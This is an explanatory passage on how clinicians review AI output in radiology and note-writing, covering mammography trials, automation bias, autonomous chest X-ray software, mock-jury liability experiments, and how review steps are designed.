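The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that screening found. It can therefore rise without a fall in interval cancers. Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers than standard screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Even a 35% fall would have meant only 33 fewer. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected until the next screening or longer.

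Finding the additional cancers early may still save lives. The expert panel is optimistic because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But small invasive cancers can also grow slowly, so results from later screening rounds would be more convincing.

### Why the trial doesn't measure automation bias

MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can drop the second reader for most mammograms without a large rise in interval cancers. It compared two complete ways of running a programme, which is the comparison a health service needs when choosing between them.

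The trial can't show how the AI affected each radiologist's judgement, because the AI group differed from the standard group in several ways. Fewer radiologists read each mammogram, and those who did had the software's help. Suppose that help led them to find 100 extra cancers, while low scores led them to dismiss 25 that they would otherwise have caught. The trial would record a gain of 75, just as it would if the AI had added 75 and caused no misses. The difference matters to anyone designing the review, since a better display might help radiologists catch those 25.

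To measure automation bias, researchers need to compare how radiologists judge the same mammograms with and without the AI's output, as the NHS experiment did. MASAI also does not show how radiologists respond to reading alone. A radiologist who knows that she is the only reader can infer that the AI gave a low score and might relax, or she might look harder because nobody else will read the mammogram.

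### A warning after the radiologist has decided

In PRAIM, a German study, one part of the AI's output stayed hidden until the radiologist had made up her mind. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. Each radiologist could choose, for each mammogram, whether to use viewing software from Vara, a Berlin company listed among the authors' affiliations.

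The software labelled 57% of the mammograms "normal" in the worklist. It also had what Vara calls a safety net for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these mammograms without any marks. If she judged one unsuspicious, a warning appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and she had to decide whether to keep or change her assessment.

| Mammograms in the AI group | Number |
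|---|---|
| AI score high enough for a warning | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious, so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

This order has two advantages over showing marks from the start. The radiologist searches the whole mammogram unprompted, and the software interrupts her only when it disagrees with her. Radiologists rejected just over half of the warnings, so they weren't accepting them automatically. The researchers won't know whether those rejections were right until they have followed the women for two to three years.

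Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be a slight overestimate, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of them independently.

The warning can help only when the AI detects a cancer that the radiologist missed. When the AI misses a cancer, no warning appears, and if the mammogram is labelled "normal", the radiologist sees that incorrect label before she starts reading. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label may usefully "exploit automation bias" by discouraging unnecessary recalls.

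The study's raw counts give little support to that idea. In the AI group, radiologists sent 5.2% of the mammograms labelled normal to a consensus conference and recalled 1.2% of the women. In the control group, where both radiologists reported without Vara's viewer, the figures for mammograms the AI would have labelled normal were 5.1% and 1.1%.

The cancer counts are more worrying. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 normal-labelled mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The shortfall of 16 might be cancers that radiologists overlooked because of the label, but with counts this small it could also be due to chance or a different mix of women. Even if the label did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the warning helped them find far more than that.

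Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal, 30 on one with neither a label nor a warning, and 99 on one with a safety-net warning. Sixteen seconds for four images may be enough when the breast is easy to read. The researchers couldn't time readings in the control group, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from the label.

Another way to protect the radiologist's judgement is to hide the AI's output from her altogether. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues report that in that study, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists did.

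### When radiologists choose which cases to read with AI

In PRAIM, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, while recalls stayed about the same. However, the mammograms were not assigned at random, and the radiologists' choices nearly made the comparison unreliable.

The worklist showed the "normal" labels before anyone opened a mammogram. Some radiologists read the mammograms labelled normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. As a result, the AI group contained more easy cases, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan.

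The researchers estimated how likely each mammogram was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI classified it as normal. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that could have ended up in either group. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. After adjustment, the gap in cancers more than doubled, and the AI group had slightly fewer recalls than the other group.

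The team checked the method in several ways. One was a comparison in which AI could have had no effect, and it showed almost no difference between the groups. But the adjustment can't correct for every reason a radiologist might have had for choosing one viewer. Among mammograms without a "normal" label, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group scored high enough for a warning, so the AI group may have started with slightly more visible cancers.

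The count of 204 cancers found after warnings doesn't depend on comparing the groups. It amounts to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0, so the gain is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

It is less clear how much the extra detections helped women. About 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancers detected per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never have become dangerous. Unlike MASAI, PRAIM has not yet reported results on interval cancers.

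### If nobody read the normal mammograms

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if radiologists had never read the mammograms labelled normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers and recalled 15% fewer women than with standard double reading.

In the AI group, radiologists read the 154,891 mammograms labelled normal, found 20 cancers among them, and recalled 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer. The mean reading time was 39 seconds per mammogram. If two radiologists each spent that long, the reading took about 3,400 hours in total, or 170 hours for each cancer found.

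This was a calculation, and the radiologists in the study did read all those mammograms. As with the embolism rollout, it leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so the true number among the mammograms labeled "normal" could be much higher than 20. It also assumes that radiologists would perform just as well on a worklist with no easy cases.

MASAI supports going from two readers to one for mammograms with lower scores, but it doesn't fill this gap because it had no group without a human reader.

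### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Software can already report some chest X-rays in Europe without a human reader. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, finds X-rays that it can call normal with high confidence and writes their final reports. In 2022 it received a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a medical device in the EU. According to *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (Fischer, 2022), the mark allows its use in 32 European countries, and the company expected it to automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting.

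The imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit. Sectra's product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, describes normal X-rays as "signed off automatically, without a radiologist read". The other X-rays go to the worklist in order of priority. Sectra recommends the product for departments that already use a semi-autonomous version.

The public evidence on ChestLink comes largely from its maker, Oxipit. In a press release, the company (Oxipit, 2022) describes a preprint by researchers in Finland who ran ChestLink on 10,000 chest X-rays from primary care. ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, and the company says it missed no critical findings. By the usual definitions, these figures mean it would leave 998 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist and clear 364 of every 1,000 normal ones.

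An X-ray that ChestLink clears is more likely to be abnormal in a group of patients where abnormal X-rays are more common. If 10% of X-rays are abnormal, about one in 1,600 of those cleared would be abnormal. If half are abnormal, as they might be on a ward of very sick patients, one in 183 of those cleared would be. Both calculations assume that the software performs as it did in Finland.

AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports another company claim, that ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. The claim about errors depends heavily on who decided which ones were relevant. The pilot sites are unnamed, and it is unclear how many hospitals now let the software sign reports by itself. Before ChestLink goes live at a hospital, Oxipit runs it on that hospital's past X-rays to estimate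 how many it could clear, which at least tests it on local patients.

### Where the law still requires a person

A CE mark allows a company to sell the software for this purpose, but a hospital in Great Britain may not use it without a radiologist. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require employers to ensure that somebody records a clinical evaluation of every X-ray, CT scan and mammogram. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026), guidance published in August, explains that an "operator", a trained person whom the employer has authorised, must carry out this evaluation. AI may help that person to prioritise, interpret and decide.

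The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* says more bluntly that such software "cannot be used autonomously". It adds that it isn't binding and that only a court could give a definitive ruling. The regulations concern ionising radiation, so they don't cover MRI or ultrasound.

After a debate at a British radiology conference, Oxipit suggested in *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) that the legal concerns fade if a radiologist can sign the automatic report and the hospital has a robust quality assurance process. But a radiologist who signs these reports without looking at the images is rubber-stamping them. Under the College's guidance, someone who delegates a task remains responsible for it and must ensure that the work is overseen, reviewed or checked, which a signature alone wouldn't do.

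US federal hospital standards are also an obstacle, because they require the practitioner to sign the radiology report. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, wants to change the rules so that radiologists read mammograms only when AI flags them as abnormal. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* quotes him as promising "major savings".

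### The case for dropping sign-off

Delay is a more persuasive argument than cost for using fewer human readers. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Some of those patients have cancer. Requiring a radiologist to read every normal X-ray protects the few patients whom the AI would wrongly clear, but it lengthens the wait for everyone else, and nobody records the harm from that delay as an AI error.

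AI that only assists radiologists may not shorten the queue at all. The Royal College of Radiologists' position paper *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (January 2026) reports that 56% of radiology departments saw no effect of AI on their workload and 37% saw an increase. One would expect this if a radiologist must still read everything.

Another argument is that a radiologist who almost never finds anything learns not to expect it. If her review becomes a formality, her signature gives patients and hospitals a false sense of safety. It might be more honest to remove the signature and have her spend the time on scans where she is likely to find something.

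### The case for keeping it

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death". PRAIM's figures don't support that as a general claim, since radiologists found only one cancer in every 7,700 mammograms the software labelled normal. But the harm depends on the threshold. The product in Al-Bazzaz's study missed almost a third of cancers at its chosen setting, and software that misses that many would do great harm if a hospital let it clear mammograms on its own.

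A more lasting objection is that a report has to answer a clinical question. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if his chest X-ray is normal. An automatic report of "no abnormality" could be accurate and still lead his doctor to stop investigating. They also point out that the profession has no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. Changes that would be alarming in a young adult may be expected in an older patient with chronic lung disease.

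Errors are also harder to find without a human reader. Hospitals check the quality of their reports partly by comparing one radiologist's reading with another's, and they can't do this when no human has read the X-ray. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI clears. This would work, but slowly, because at a rate of one error in 1,600 X-rays, radiologists would have to read 1,600 on average to find one. In the meantime, a software update or a new X-ray machine could have changed the error rate.

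Responsibility is also unsettled. The instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the health professional responsible for any decision, which makes little sense when no professional saw the image. Patients seem to care about this. In polling that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

Radiologists might also get worse at their remaining work. They learn what is normal by seeing many normal images, and a worklist of only difficult cases would be more tiring. Hospitals could reduce this problem by returning some normal X-rays to the list, but this would use up some of the time saved.

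Current evidence supports going from two human readers to one in breast screening much more strongly than it supports going from one to none. Having no human reader may still be justified for chest X-rays of low-risk patients, but only a trial that follows the patients whose images nobody read could show this.

### What colleges and regulators said in 2026

The Royal College of Radiologists takes a similar position. Its January paper calls autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" but accepts that it could play a greater role in time. The College wants regulators to require more evidence for more autonomous products. It also wants a national debate on liability, and lists sole manufacturer responsibility as one model others have proposed for autonomous tools. In *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, the College and two other professional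 bodies said that AI must "enhance, not replace" clinical expertise.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September. The commission called for a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). It had earlier discussed treating autonomous systems somewhat like trainee doctors, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. The systems would have to show their ability over time before taking on more complex work.

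That approach would give software such as ChestLink a route to autonomy, starting with the X-rays on which a mistake is least likely. The government would still have to amend the radiation regulations, according to Nash and colleagues. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) says a cross-government response to its recommendations will follow separately.

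## How mock juries judge radiologists who used AI

As long as a radiologist signs the report, a patient can sue her over a missed finding. Nobody knows yet how courts will treat the AI's answer, because most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest take years. A research group at Brown University has therefore asked members of the public to judge radiologists in invented cases, as jurors would.

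### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

The group's first experiment, published in NEJM AI in May 2025, had 1,334 adults in two cohorts. One cohort read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the other about one who missed lung cancer. Within each cohort, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the case. Everyone then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient for each version.

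| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, mock jurors were almost 17 percentage points more likely to side against the radiologist when the AI had caught the bleed the radiologist missed than when the radiologist had used no AI. When the AI missed the bleed too, the result was not clearly different from using no AI, since a six-point gap could easily be chance with about 130 people in each version.

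Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the gains were only six or seven points and could be due to chance. The disclosed rates are plausible and close to those in the invented queue of 100 scans for pulmonary embolism.

Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people fall into "thinking that AI is magic and gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). If so, any error rate helps the defence by reminding jurors that the software makes mistakes. This explains the effect of the 50% figure well, because jurors who know that half of the flags are false can see why a radiologist has to overrule many of them. It explains the effect of the 1% figure less well, because software that is right 99 times out of 100 when it finds nothing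 sounds very reliable, and jurors may have concluded that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

The harsher verdicts also have some rational basis. If software found the bleed, that is some evidence that the bleed was visible, though an algorithm can pick up patterns that a competent radiologist would not.

### Reading before and after the AI

The group's second experiment, published in Nature Health on 10 March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. Doctors then give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for a patient who is bleeding. The patient suffers irreversible brain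 damage and sues.

Researchers randomly assigned 282 mock jurors to one of two versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan. In one version, he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it without the AI and then again with it, and missed the bleed both times.

| Radiologist's procedure | Participants | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI's result | 142 | 106 (74.6%) |
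| One reading before the AI's result and one after | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

The difference is about 22 points, but allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, but the increase calculated from the counts is 41%.

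The two experiments used the same basic case, so their results can be roughly compared. The 74.6% is close to the 72.9% in the first experiment, and the 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient when there was no AI. A first reading without AI therefore seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for contradicting a correct flag.

It is unclear which part of the procedure persuaded people, because the second radiologist both read the scan twice and formed his own view before seeing the AI's. The preprint acknowledges this. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice but only after the AI flagged it, would have separated the two effects. Penn State notes that the study did not explore people's reasons. One suggestion in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* is that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but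 that can't be quite right, since the radiologist in this case overruled it. Jurors may instead have thought that he dismissed the alert without much effort.

The mock jurors gave the radiologist credit for reading the scan twice, although he or she missed the bleed both times. Their approval doesn't show whether reading the scan before seeing the AI result helps radiologists find more bleeds. In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said each practice must weigh reading time against legal risk for itself. A practice that adopted the second reading only for legal protection could easily let it become a formality. The mock jurors had to accept that both readings took place, but a real patient's lawyer could ask for the viewing logs.

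### From vignettes to courtrooms

These participants read a short vignette and answered alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with one another before they decide. Real jurors may also have to decide whether the missed finding caused the harm, which participants who read the brain-bleed vignette did not have to do.

The absolute percentages are therefore a poor guide to real verdicts. More than half of the participants sided with the patient even when the radiologist had used no AI, yet research quoted by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, found that physicians win roughly 80% to 90% of malpractice cases that reach a jury verdict. Part of the gap may exist because insurers can settle the cases they expect to lose before a jury decides them. The differences between versions are more likely to carry over to real trials, but expert testimony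 could shrink them, since a defence expert would presumably tell the jury about false alarms anyway.

Hindsight is a problem in both settings. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that lay jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality that they can see once someone points it out. A correct AI flag probably makes this worse, because the patient's lawyer can say that the software flagged the abnormality at the time.

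German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than lay jurors in such cases, so *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople. It reused the vignette from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In the vignette, a woman with ovarian cancer is harmed after chemotherapy, and her doctor has either accepted or rejected the AI's advice to give a standard or a nonstandard dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

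Among the Americans, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it. A doctor who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 against its advice. Following the AI's advice therefore raised the score by about 0.4 points for either dose. The German physicians were more lenient overall, but they too judged a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose more harshly if the AI had advised against it, so medical training evidently doesn't remove the effect.

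Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI. This eases the worry that doctors will ignore good AI advice, but it is less reassuring if we rely on them to reject bad advice.

### The incentive to agree

In the bleed case, mock jurors sided with the patient 73% of the time when the radiologist overruled a correct AI flag, and 50% of the time when she and the AI both missed the bleed. The 23-point gap depends on whether the AI flagged the scan, which the radiologist doesn't control, so it doesn't measure the benefit of deferring to the AI. Once a scan is flagged, she can only choose whether to report a bleed, so the relevant comparison for her is between the penalty for a miss and the consequences of a false alarm.

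Suppose that being held liable for a missed bleed would be 100 times as bad for the radiologist as reporting a bleed that isn't there. Let *p* be the chance of a bleed after she has looked at the scan, and *q* the chance of being held liable if she misses one. If she considers only her own interests, she should report "no bleeding" only if 100 × *p* × *q* is less than 1 − *p*, or equivalently, if *p* is less than 1 / (1 + 100*q*). The table uses the mock jurors' percentages for *q*.

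| Situation | *q* | "No bleeding" pays if the chance of a bleed is below |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 1 in 57 |
| Flagged | 72.9% | 1 in 74 |
| Flagged, jurors know that half of flags are false | 48.8% | 1 in 50 |
| Not flagged | 50.0% | 1 in 51 |
| Not flagged, jurors know that 1% of negatives are wrong | 34.0% | 1 in 35 |

The 100-to-1 ratio is invented, and radiologists don't do this calculation when they read scans. But the table suggests that most of the pressure to report a doubtful finding exists without AI, because a missed bleed has much worse consequences than a false alarm. An AI flag adds to that pressure. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests.

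Unflagged scans are the greater worry. Without AI, a radiologist would find it worth reporting a faint speck with a 1 in 40 chance of being a bleed, but not if jurors would excuse her for missing it because highly accurate software had missed it too. Telling juries the AI's error rates is fair to radiologists and would make them freer to reject false flags. But it would also reduce the penalty for missing what the AI missed, and catching those misses is the purpose of reading unflagged scans in full.

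*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of whether radiologists respond to such incentives. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The AI was fake, and the researchers had made it wrong on 12 of the X-rays. Before one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved, and before another, that they would be.

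| | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless follow-up on 8 healthy patients the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer on 4 patients the AI called normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Both kinds of error were more common when the results stayed on record, as one would expect if radiologists feared that someone would later use a disagreement against them. Only the difference in needless follow-ups was statistically significant. The analysis covered five radiologists, so 5.5 points on eight images is about two readings out of 40. Most of the harm came from seeing the wrong answer, whether or not it stayed on record. But nobody could sue these radiologists, so keeping a record might have a larger effect in practice.

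According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. These records let a hospital investigate what went wrong. Two readings out of 40 are a weak reason to destroy the records, but the hospital should expect the records to influence the people it is monitoring.

### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

The usual defence of personal liability is that people check more carefully when they must answer for the result. Some experiments support this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable. *Check the box!*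 (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier flight simulation, being responsible for overall performance or accuracy also reduced automation bias.

In Kupfer and colleagues' own experiment, participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They checked the underlying data more when told that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision.

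Professional pilots responded much as Kupfer's participants did. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more often, so this doesn't show that a rule or a lawsuit can create the feeling.

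The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that were never there. Similarly, a doctor may sincerely testify that she checked the dose in a draft when she did not.

Malpractice law influences doctors less directly than an experimenter's instructions do. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and found that greater liability was generally not associated with better care. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review had pooled subtle changes in the law with other measures of risk, such as claims and insurance premiums, which may have hidden real effects. It added that physicians often don't fully understand the law and don't respond to actual differences in their liability risk. The objection is a fair criticism of the review, but it does little to support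 the claim that liability makes doctors careful, because a change in the law that doctors barely notice can't do much to change how they read a draft.

The kind of incentive also affects how much people rely on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI advice partly because the usual arrangements give them little reason to think for themselves. In its experiments, a dynamic incentive scheme reduced overreliance, while a static one led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. Malpractice liability seems a poor incentive by comparison. It follows only a small fraction of errors, years later, and if real jurors judge as the mock jurors did, it punishes some useful disagreement with AI more than agreement.

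### Who is exposed when a signed note is wrong

Suppose the doctor of the woman with sore shoulders signs a draft that records fifty milligrams of prednisolone instead of fifteen. A colleague later renews the prescription from the note, and the patient is harmed. The doctor who signed is the obvious person to sue. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes whether or not AI wrote the notes. The colleague who copied an unusual dose and the clinic that employs them both may also be liable. A claim against the vendor would probably be harder, because the vendor supplied the draft on the understanding that a doctor would check it.

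Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer it interviewed, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such cases take a long time to surface.

There don't seem to be any mock-jury experiments on notes either, and the radiology results apply only loosely. A doctor who signs a wrong draft has agreed with the AI, and agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist in the bleed case. Jurors might be stricter with the doctor because she was in the room and knew what she had prescribed. They might also penalize doctors, as they did radiologists, for overruling a correct AI. If the draft recorded that the patient had blurred vision, and the doctor deleted the line to shorten the note, a lawyer who obtained the original draft could show that the AI had recorded the symptom correctly.

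Malpractice insurers have begun to warn about how clinicians review AI-drafted notes. Healthcare Dive reports that the Texas Medical Liability Trust expects clinicians to spend less time and effort reviewing notes as they come to rely on AI scribes. It warns that they may approve notes without properly checking them or assume the scribe captured everything important.

Other experts recommended that hospitals:

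- approve products centrally and start with a pilot
- treat every AI note as a draft that the clinician must verify before signing
- set deadlines so that clinicians review notes while they still remember the visit
- use prompts in the record system to confirm medications, doses and allergies
- retrain staff after software updates and keep auditing notes after the pilot ends.

This is good advice, but the hospital has to carry out nearly all of it. An individual doctor can't choose the product, shorten her clinic list or audit the scribe's accuracy across a thousand notes. Yet the article concludes that the simplest precaution is to remind clinicians that they are responsible for patient care. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, that was the kind of reminder that didn't work.

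### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this mismatch a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage that followed, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in presenting her work that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system's reputation, because the human operator absorbs the blame.

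A doctor who signs AI drafts can fit this description closely. She didn't choose the software's settings or train the model, and she may have neither the time nor the recording to check its work. Jennifer Geetter, a health lawyer, told Healthcare Dive that when a patient says something unclear, a human scribe would be more comfortable asking about it, whereas an AI scribe records one interpretation without flagging it. The doctor then reads that interpretation stated as fact and has no reason to suspect it was a guess. If it is wrong, her signature makes the failure look like hers alone.

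A strong reply is that someone has to check the note last, and the doctor is better placed to do it than anyone else. She heard the patient, she knows what she prescribed, and she can correct fifty to fifteen in seconds. The vendor has never met the patient and can't tell which dose the doctor intended. If she could escape liability by blaming the software, she would have less reason to read the draft. She also accepted the role when she signed, and she could have refused to sign a note she had no time to read.

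The reply is convincing when the draft gives the wrong dose, but much less so when it leaves out a warning, because many competent doctors would probably miss the omission. A radiologist has more control because she has the full images, though AI marks can still change where she looks.

The person best placed to fix one note may not be the one best placed to reduce errors overall. UC Davis doctors reported serious errors in about 53 of every 1,000 drafts. If doctors catch a third of them, as physicians did with the wrong replies to patients' messages, about 35 remain. If a vendor halved the errors in its drafts and doctors still caught a third, about 18 would remain. To get the same result through review alone, doctors would have to catch two thirds of the errors.

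A legal system can hold more than one party liable. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, traditional doctrine places liability squarely on clinicians, but AI complicates this because people and software now share the decision. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

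Sharing liability would make most sense if each party answered for what it controls. The doctor would be liable for an error she had the time and evidence to find, the hospital for a schedule that left her no time to look, and the vendor for an error rate it knew about and didn't reduce.

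## How review steps compare, and how to design and test them

How a hospital arranges the review largely determines whether a clinician has the time and evidence to find an error. The table compares five arrangements.

| Case | What the AI produces | What the reviewer can check it against | When the reviewer sees it | Hardest error to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | A draft note | Her memory, her prescriptions and earlier notes, plus the recording or transcript if the clinic keeps them | Minutes after the visit, or as late as the next day | Something said in the visit that the draft leaves out |
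| Reply to a patient's message | A draft reply | The patient's message and record | Before she has written anything | Unclear, since physicians missed wrong facts and missing advice about equally often |
| CT scan with triage | A flag, or no flag | All the images, earlier scans and the reason for the request | Before or during her reading | A clot or bleed without a flag |
| Mammogram with AI marks | Scores and marks | All the images and earlier mammograms | During her reading | A cancer without a mark |
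| Mammogram with a delayed warning | A "normal" label, or a warning | All the images and earlier mammograms | The label before she reads, the warning after she has decided | A cancer labelled "normal" |

Omission is the weak point in nearly all of them, though the evidence for this is firmer in imaging than in notes.

The main difference is that a radiologist has every image, while a doctor reviewing a note relies on her memory unless the clinic has kept the recording or transcript. Even with a recording, the doctor's check is slower, because listening to a 15-minute visit takes 15 minutes, while a radiologist can look over a mammogram in 30 seconds.

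An omission in a note can also spread to other records. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides for an April 2026 National Academies workshop, Lee describes a physician who takes five seconds to sign a note that omits a symptom. The symptom is then also missing from the patient's problem list and from disease registries, and the next AI summary treats the note as confirmed history.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

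An AI can't influence a radiologist's judgement if she records it before seeing the AI's answer. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a prospective screening study that used AI only after two radiologists had finished reading. If both had decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram as suspicious, an arbitrator made the final decision. These extra checks found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls, and 83.3% of the additional cancers were invasive. Since the AI could only add a check, a wrong "normal" from it did no harm. However, the programme has to pay for the software and the arbitrator on top of the two readers.

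The first reading loses its value if the radiologist abandons it when the AI disagrees. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes a physician who found a cancer unaided, then withdrew the finding because the software had missed it. A hospital could require a second opinion before anyone drops a finding because of a negative AI result.

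Triage software's result can't be completely hidden from the radiologist, because a scan's place at the top of the worklist reveals it. Moving up a few randomly chosen unflagged scans as well would make the position less informative. In the invented queue with 18 flagged scans, two extra scans at five minutes each would delay a flagged one by ten minutes at most. That delay seems small, although ten minutes may matter for a bleeding patient.

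For a visit note, the equivalent is to write part of it without the AI. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, can insert any of four AI-drafted sections and write the rest themselves. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who spoke at the National Academies workshop, doesn't use the drafted assessment and plan at all, because "writing IS part of my process for critical thinking". She also described a visit in which she and a patient decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

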